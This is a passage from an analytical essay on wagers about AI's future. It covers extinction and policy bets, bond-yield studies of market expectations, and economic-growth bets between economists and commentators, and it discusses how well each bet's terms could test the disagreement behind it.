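To deal with the problem of later danger, pessimists could make several bets with different deadlines, or bet on what happens if dangerous AI arrives. In the comments on Caplan's announcement, a reader said he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 in return for $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI that does not share human values and the world survives. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky should expect to gain only if he puts the chance of that combination below 1%. The bet tests his central claim more directly than a deadline does, but it may never be settled, because there may never be such an AI. The two men would also have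 to agree on whether the AI shared human values.

### Betting on policy instead

Lermen proposed that pessimists should bet on the adoption of policies that would make survival more likely. His examples included a US moratorium on new data centres, a meaningful agreement on advanced AI between the United States and China, and a federal AI safety law. If the policy is adopted, the pessimist wins money and expects to live longer to use it. If it is not, she loses money that she expected to have little time to spend. Her opponent only needs to disagree about how likely the policy is, and can take the bet without any view about extinction.

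Suppose Ana thinks a moratorium is 20% likely, and that her chance of survival would be 80% with it and 40% without it. Suppose also that she would otherwise save her money, which will be worth something to her only if she survives. She can then gain by paying up to 33 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the moratorium passes, even though she thinks that is only 20% likely.

The advantage disappears if she would otherwise spend the money today, because she would be giving up something she could certainly enjoy for a 20% chance of winning a dollar that she would have only an 80% chance of living to use. The contract would then be worth 16 cents to her. Lermen's proposal therefore works better for pessimists who already save than for those who take Caplan's advice and spend.

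One reader also pointed out that a $100 bet on a moratorium offers $100 to anyone who can profit by blocking it, and ties up money Ana could have spent supporting it. Another doubted that money would be most valuable after a strong policy had passed. If Ana wants to use her winnings to reduce the danger, she might need them more after a policy has narrowly failed.

A policy bet has another weakness as evidence about AI. Ana's willingness to pay 33 cents depends on both what she expects politicians to do and how likely she thinks she is to survive, and an onlooker who sees only the price can't separate the two. The result would mostly show who understood Washington politics better, as with the Forecasting Research Institute's question about compulsory testing.

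### What bond yields reveal

Researchers have also looked for beliefs about extinction in the government bond market, where far more money is at stake than in any private bet. In 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that real interest rates should be high if people expect transformative AI soon, whether they expect it to go well or badly. People who expect to be dead have little reason to save, and people who expect to be rich have less need to. In both cases people lend less, so borrowers must pay higher interest.

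In a standard economic model, the real interest rate is roughly ρ + δ + γ*g*, where ρ measures people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to them. One extra percentage point of yearly extinction risk raises the rate by one point, and one extra point of growth raises it by two if γ is 2.

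Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low in 2023. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. Critics replied that an investor who expects doom has no good way to profit from being right. She can spend more of her own money, but tens of millions of people would have to do the same before interest rates moved. On this view, low rates show that most savers are not preparing for doom, but not that well-informed investors have considered and dismissed it.

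Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at how bond yields change when AI news arrives. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured yields on ordinary US Treasury bonds and on inflation-protected bonds from 30 trading days before each release to 30 after it. They started before the release because some outsiders get access to a model before the public does.

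Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To test whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, matching the number of real releases in each year, and compared the changes in yields. After a correction for testing many kinds of bond, the fall was statistically significant over a window of 15 trading days on each side (p = 0.039) but not over 30 (p = 0.132).

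They then split the releases by whether the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI had moved earlier or later. The falls in yields were concentrated around the 17 releases after which the forecast moved earlier, and were significant there over both windows (p = 0.007 and 0.040). Yields did not change significantly around the other 13. No single release explained the pattern, although removing certain sets of two or three could make the result insignificant.

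The simple theory predicts the opposite, because good news about AI should raise yields if investors expect either a boom or a catastrophe. Taken literally, the model Andrews and Farboodi use implies that the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome means either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. Over 30 releases, the reduction in that yearly chance adds up to almost three points. Andrews and Farboodi found these numbers surprisingly large and considered other explanations.

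Ordinary and inflation-protected bonds would both be worthless to investors after extinction, so a change in the risk of extinction alone should not affect the ratio of their prices. That ratio did change for bonds with longer maturities, so investors must have changed their minds about something besides the risk of extinction.

AI may instead make some people rich while the people who buy safe bonds become poorer or more anxious, so they save more. Caleb Maresca models this possibility in a paper whose abstract was reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his main scenario, growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. If he is right, investors could expect an enormous boom even while bond yields are low. Other economists have suggested that wealthy people save much of what they gain from AI, or that faster growth would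 make US government debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for the last idea, because the cost of insuring against a US default hardly changed around the releases.

The choice of AI models also affects the result. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open models, which anyone can download, for a total of 47 releases. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 points around the release of closed models and rose by about the same amount around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. Investors have no obvious reason to think that closed models make doom less likely and open models make it more likely by the same amount. Björkegren acknowledged that the release dates might coincide with other events that move bond prices.

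Andrews and Farboodi concluded that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, and the pattern they found in the Metaculus forecasts partly supports this. But we can't tell from bond yields whether investors fear extinction, because yields moved in the wrong direction and several theories can explain why. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's expectations of rapid growth had not shown up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

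Even a sharp rise in yields would not show whether investors expected a boom or a catastrophe. Caplan has a bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, that deliberately combines the two. According to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but has not decided whether the change will be good or bad.

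## Can bets on the economy test what bets on AI ability cannot?

In July 2023 Caplan already thought he would probably lose his exam bet with Barnett, but he made a second bet against him, on economic growth. They disagreed about how much AI would speed up growth, which no exam could settle. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan argued that however good a technology seems, it faces hundreds of bottlenecks, and the political ones are the worst. A company with a brilliant AI may still have to wait a decade for building permits. Barnett argued that companies can copy software and make chips much faster than people can raise children, so a workforce of AIs could grow very quickly, and the economy with it.

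The gap between AI's abilities and its economic effects has since become easier to see. In August 2026 an OpenAI model solved ten long-standing research problems, and Litt conceded his bet within days. In the year to that quarter, output per hour in American businesses rose by 2.1%, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Forecasts of AI's future economic effects differ widely. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to US output over ten years, with people who think world output could grow by more than 30% a year.

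Another reason to bet on the economy, according to Freddie deBoer, a writer sceptical of AI, is that unemployment and wages are more or less objective, whereas people can redefine AGI endlessly (quoted in Kling's *AI and the Economy*). Developers also can't train a model on the answers, as they can with a published benchmark.

Economic bets are much more informative if the dramatic event happens than if it doesn't. Its absence could mean that AI fell short, that businesses were slow to use it, or that the statistics missed the change.

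| Expects a large effect | Doubts it | Event | Deadline | Stakes | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen | Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho | US output per person rises 15% above its earlier peak within a year | End of 2033 | $60,000 against $240,000 | 20% |
| Matthew Barnett | Bryan Caplan | World output in some year is 30% above its previous peak | Start of 2043 | $500 against $2,000 | 20% |
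| Holden Karnofsky | Bryan Caplan | World output reaches four times its 2024 level, or falls to half of it | End of 2044 | $1,000 against $5,000 | 17% |
| Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist | Robert Gordon, an economist | US output per hour grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from 2020 | End of 2029 | $400 each | 50% |
| Scott Alexander (did not accept) | Freddie deBoer | At least one of 17 economic measures leaves a set range | February 2029 | $5,000, presumably each | 50% |

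### Growth of 15% in a year

MacAskill and Moll's bet is by far the largest of these. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), it consists of three separate bets at the same odds. MacAskill risks $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, and Albanie and Cohen each risk $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho.

The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached at least a year earlier. US output per person grew roughly 2% a year over the 20th century, as a participant in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection* noted, so that side needs about seven years of normal growth in a single year.

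The bettors worked out the terms on X in two days. Moll posted the rule about the earlier peak, which protects his own side. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 in a slump and returned to 100 a year later, it would have grown by 17.6%, but Americans would be no richer than before the slump. Under Moll's rule, output per person would have to reach 115.

MacAskill posted a clause that counts only humans as people, which protects those betting on a boom. Suppose output rose by 30% while official statisticians began to count AI systems as residents, increasing the recorded population by 20%. Without the clause, output per head would rise by only 8%, and MacAskill would lose despite the boom.

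Another clause deals with revisions, since the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which publishes the US growth figures, releases several estimates for each quarter. The bet settles as soon as any release shows a qualifying quarter. The exception is when growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, in which case the bettors wait for the third estimate. Later revisions don't reopen the bet, so the loser could pay on a first estimate of 16% that the BEA later cuts to 14%.

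The stakes rise with consumer prices, so inflation won't reduce their real value. Nobody pays in advance, which avoids seven years of lost interest, but the winners must trust the losers to pay, and Ho could owe $200,000 in 2026 dollars. The bettors also put off choosing a judge, so if they disagree about the result, they will first have to agree on who should decide it.

If MacAskill won, Moll would give the $40,000 to a charity that works on AI safety or on reducing the risk of a global catastrophe, but the explosive growth would have begun by then.

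Tabarrok had called a bet a tax on bullshit. He wrote on Marginal Revolution that he didn't think either side was bullshitting, and that he would side with Moll.

### What a "no" would leave open

A win for MacAskill's side would be strong but not conclusive evidence, because the terms don't require AI to be the cause. US output grew by 18.9% in 1942, during the mobilisation for the Second World War, and another effort on that scale might win that side the bet without AI.

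A win for Moll's side would be much weaker evidence than a loss. Suppose an observer starts at 50:50 between the two views, and thinks the fast-growth view implies a 30% chance of such a year by 2033 and the sceptical view implies 2%. If such a year occurred, she would move to 94:6 in favour of fast growth, but if none occurred by 2033, she would move only to 58:42 in favour of the sceptics.

The threshold is also so high that Moll could win in a world much more like the one MacAskill expects. Moll would still win if output per person grew by 10% a year for the last five years of the bet, which would make Americans 61% richer, compared with 10% at the usual rate. The bettors could have learned more by setting several thresholds, such as 4%, 8% and 15%, or by making the payment depend on the fastest growth recorded, as Simon and Ehrlich made theirs depend on the price of metals. Christiano's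 2022 counter-offer to Yudkowsky used a lower rate, 10%, but required it to last four years.

Because of its deadline, the bet can also fail to separate people who disagree about whether automation would cause explosive growth. In *The Great Inflection*, one participant put the chance of explosive growth at 65% once AI automates the vast majority of the tasks people do. His opponent put it at 10% to 20%. Both estimates assumed that automation had happened, whenever it came. Suppose they also agreed that there was a 30% chance of automation on that scale early enough to affect growth by 2033, and that explosive growth would not happen without it. The first would then give explosive growth by 2033 a 19.5% chance (0.30 × 0.65), and the second would give it 3% to 6%. Neither would have a reason to take MacAskill's side of the bet at his odds.

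So the bet pits people who expect both early automation and huge effects from it against everyone else, including people who are confident that AI will cause explosive growth in the 2040s. It therefore doesn't separate people who believe in explosive growth from people who don't.

### A threshold that ordinary growth can reach

Brynjolfsson and Gordon bet on a much lower threshold. Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, predicted that output per hour in American private business outside farming would grow by more than 1.8% a year on average from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. Gordon answered that the historical record did not support that figure (*The coming productivity growth*, 2021). The loser will give $400 to charities recommended by GiveWell. Brynjolfsson told Marketplace that it was "more of a reputational bet" (*Economists are betting on an AI productivity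 boom*, 2025).

How bold the prediction was depends on which figures one uses for the previous decade. According to a colleague of Brynjolfsson's in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Gordon pointed out that productivity growth had averaged only 1.1% a year in the 2010s. From that starting point, growth would have to rise by more than 60% for the prediction to come true. The economist Syverson (2026) puts the 2010s average at about 1.5%, so a 20% increase would be enough. The two may have used different series or vintages of the data. The prediction doesn't specify which vintage will count, so a close result could lead to the kind of argument that MacAskill and Moll tried to rule out.

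Brynjolfsson seems to be ahead. In August 2026, 14 forecasters gave his side a 66% chance on Metaculus' *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year*. It is much less clear that AI is the reason. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the US Federal Reserve concluded that AI's effect on productivity appeared small so far, and that the recent pickup probably had causes older than the spread of generative AI. Even Daniel Rock, a co-author of Brynjolfsson who expects him to win, thinks that the AI now affecting the productivity figures is the machine learning of the 2010s, and that systems like ChatGPT are too recent to matter yet.

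Businesses can also raise output per hour for a while by running people and machines harder. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, noted that productivity grew at an annual rate of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025, but by only 0.2% over the year on a measure that removes this effect. (The first figure covers a single quarter and the second a full year, so the contrast is less neat than it looks.)

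Frey thinks the economy would be fortunate if AI matched the computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, when productivity grew by about 3% a year. Someone who shared his doubts could sensibly take Brynjolfsson's side of the bet, because growth could fall well short of 3% and still easily beat 1.8%. The bet separates people who expected growth as slow as in the previous decade from people who expected faster growth. It can't show whether AI will transform the economy, which is what most people arguing about AI want to know.

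Timing could also make Brynjolfsson lose his bet even if his theory is right. He expects a powerful new technology to hold down measured productivity at first, while companies spend money and effort reorganising, and to raise it later. He thinks the 2025 figures show the United States entering the second phase. If that phase is only starting, the decade his bet covers could end before most of the benefits arrive.

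### Seventeen ways to lose

In February 2026 deBoer offered to bet Alexander $5,000 that the American economy would still be basically normal in three years. He listed 17 conditions, all of which had to hold on 14 February 2029. For instance, unemployment could be no higher than 18%, and real GDP could be no more than 30% below or 35% above its level at the time of the offer.

DeBoer made these ranges so wide because he did not want to lose over something unrelated to AI. He wrote in a comment on Kling's post that thresholds were hard to set because unemployment had reached about 15% only a few years earlier, for reasons other than AI. But with ranges this wide, he would win even if unemployment reached 17%, or if the economy grew 10% a year for three years.

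One condition has the opposite fault. DeBoer would lose if any single "occupational category" in the official statistics lost half its jobs, but he did not say whether he meant one of the BLS's 23 major occupational groups or one of its many narrower ones. Kling worried about some tiny category shrinking from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. A trader on Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* suggested interpreters and translators, whose work AI already does well. Another trader refused to bet at all. He complained that deBoer could win during unprecedented growth, which would support Alexander's view, and that Alexander could win because one small occupation had collapsed in an otherwise normal economy, which would support deBoer's.

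Traders in that market gave deBoer a 61% chance in February 2026, and Kling gave him about 60%, adding that many or all of the limits would be broken within six or eight years. On Manifold's *Will the US economy still be normal*, where people could bet on each condition separately, the one about occupations stood at 71% and a commenter put the typical price at about 90%. If the other 16 conditions each had a 90% chance and all 17 were independent, deBoer would have only a 13% chance of winning. The 61% makes sense if the conditions would mostly fail together, because an economy strange enough to break one would probably break several. In that case, the full list gives an observer little more information than two or three conditions would.

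Alexander replied that his median date for AGI was in the early 2030s and that large economic effects might take a few more years. He offered the same bet for 2036, as quoted in *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026). According to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), deBoer saw this as a familiar retreat in which people make an extravagant claim and then ask for more time when challenged.

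The accusation doesn't fit Alexander. In *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 25% chance that, once it can, it will take less than three years to be doing half of them. Multiplying the two gives about 6%, and three years from the end of 2027 is well past deBoer's deadline. Alexander could have won in other ways, such as through the clause on occupations, but at even odds he needed a 50% chance to break even, and the traders gave him 39%.

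DeBoer's complaint applies better to someone like Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who predicted the same month that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. The three-year bet deBoer offered would have tested that claim very well.

DeBoer and Alexander also could not simply have changed the date to 2036. One of deBoer's conditions was that productivity would grow by no more than 20% over the whole period. That much growth would be extraordinary in three years, but over ten years Alexander could have won through ordinary growth, because 20% takes only 1.84% a year, about the rate that Brynjolfsson and Gordon are betting on.

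### Would the official figures show it?

These problems arise even if the statistics are accurate, and Karnofsky and Caplan also considered the possibility that they won't be. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year through 2044, world output is plausibly at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. They agreed to measure output "conceptually, as opposed to officially". For example, if AIs were building huge amounts in outer space for their own purposes, Caplan would have to count that output even if official statistics left it out.

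The terms make Caplan the judge of what counts, although he is a party to the bet. If he dies or cannot do it, three people he named would decide who won, but no money would change hands. Karnofsky is relying heavily on Caplan's fairness, though he has some protection because Caplan needs to find only that a qualifying year is plausible.

The Karnofsky bet has a high threshold as well. Quadrupling in 20 years takes growth of about 7.2% a year. If the world economy grew by 6% a year for two decades, it would end up 3.2 times as large, and Caplan would win although AI had done something dramatic. The bet separates people who expect a boom or a catastrophe from people like Caplan, who expects AI to work its effects over decades, as electricity did. (It covers catastrophes that leave enough people alive to pay a debt. Extinction would require a prepaid bet.)

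MacAskill and Moll rely on the official figures, which avoids disputes over economic activity in outer space. But they defined only who counts as a person and left the BEA to decide what counts as output. If AIs produced vast quantities of goods for one another and the BEA didn't count those goods, Moll would win. The fast-growth side could also win without any growth in total output. If a disaster killed 14% of Americans while automated factories kept total output constant, output per person would rise by 16%.

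GDP can miss benefits on Earth too, because it mostly counts what people pay for. Solving a famous mathematical problem adds almost nothing to GDP, since nobody buys the proof. If AI cuts the price of drafting a contract from $500 to a few cents, spending falls, and real GDP rises only if statisticians recognise the cheap contract as the same service. People may also take some of the gains as free time, as they did in the past when they grew richer. If AI raised output per hour by 15% and people worked 10% fewer hours, output per person would rise by only 3.5%. Gordon would then have lost his bet, but Moll would not be close to losing his.

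GDP can also overstate AI's usefulness. Spending on building a data centre counts as output whether or not the AI inside it ever does anything valuable, and Carollo and colleagues describe a sharp rise in this kind of investment.

Barnett's first growth bet, against Ted Sanders, partly addressed the risk that GDP might miss a boom. Barnett wins if either world output or world energy use in some year exceeds 130% of its previous peak. Energy use might reveal a boom that GDP had missed, because factories and data centres need power whoever owns them. The 30% threshold matches a common definition of explosive growth, which *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) applied to world output. Barnett's similar bet with Caplan had no energy condition.

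They did keep another useful rule, tying the stakes to the American stock market. Caplan explained that if Barnett turned out to be right, $2,000 would be a trivial sum by 2043. MacAskill and Moll adjust their stakes for consumer prices, so the winner can buy the same goods as in 2026, but the money may no longer seem like a lot in a much richer country.

But Caplan may have misread his own terms. He asked how world output was supposed to "more than double in a year" when permits take a decade. The terms require output to exceed 130% of its previous peak, which is a rise of 30%, not 130%. A 30% rise would still be astonishing, but it would be much easier to reach than the doubling he seems to have thought he was betting against.

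### A crash that revenue could not show

A proxy can also fail when it measures the wrong part of the economy, as in a 2025 bet between Remmelt, a critic of the AI companies, and a trader and forecaster called Marcus (not Gary Marcus). They agreed that AI would develop more gradually than the scenario *AI 2027* suggested. Remmelt still expected the AI market to crash, because companies were spending too much on data centres and selling products that competitors could easily match. Marcus thought customers had found AI useful and would keep paying for it.

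Remmelt bet $5,000 against Marcus's $25,000 that there would be a crash by the end of 2026, which implies a probability of 16.7%. Remmelt put his chance of winning at about 25%, so he expected to gain 0.25 × $25,000 − 0.75 × $5,000 = $2,500. Marcus put Remmelt's chance at about 4%, so he expected to gain 0.96 × $5,000 − 0.04 × $25,000 = $3,800.

They defined a crash as revenue falling below set levels at two or more of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia. They chose revenue because outsiders could check it. But Remmelt said at the time that the most likely crash was one in which investors pulled out while most subscribers kept paying, and by his own account that would probably not have met the definition.

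Early in 2026 a reader worked out that Remmelt could no longer win. In January and February, OpenAI had taken in at least $3.3 billion and Anthropic about $1.5 billion, already more than they needed to earn in the whole year for Marcus to win. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 had been $13.1 billion, so its sales would have had to fall by about three-quarters or more to count towards a crash.

Marcus asked for his money and offered to make a similar bet again. By then Remmelt had lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to one in eight, which implied an expected loss of $1,250. He promised to honour the bet, but still thought a crash in investment was fairly likely. The result supports Marcus's view that customers would keep paying, though Remmelt had mostly accepted that already. It provides very little evidence about whether investors will keep investing.

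A bet on share prices or on spending by investors would have tested the disagreement more directly, though other causes could also have affected the result. In a discussion of a similar bet, one reader argued that if shares in AI companies and the rest of the market fell by the same amount, the wider market had probably caused the fall in AI shares. Annual spending on AI was then only a few hundred billion dollars, in a world economy of about $100 trillion. The bettors could have dealt with this by requiring AI shares to fall much further than the market as a whole.

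### Betting on ability and effect together

The growth bets would be more informative if they separated when AI will be able to do most work from what happens to the economy afterwards. Bettors could agree to cancel the bet unless AI first reaches a stated level of ability, and then give the economy a fixed number of years to respond. This would have suited the two debaters in *The Great Inflection*. At odds implying a 40% chance of explosive growth, the one who said 65% would expect to gain a quarter of the pot, and his opponent would expect to gain between 20% and 30% of it. If the bet resolved no, that would count against explosive growth itself, because neither debater could blame slow progress in AI.

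The first condition would be hard to write. Alexander's definition of AGI, an AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, is close to what the bettors would need, but a judge would have to decide whether an AI could do a job that no employer had yet given it. The bet might also be cancelled after years of waiting, with nothing learned about growth.

Barnett and Caplan have come closest to this arrangement, though they didn't plan it. If Barnett wins their exam bet in 2029 and loses their growth bet in 2043, the two results together will support Caplan's argument about bottlenecks better than the growth result alone. The support would be limited, because an AI can get an A on an economics midterm long before it can run a business.
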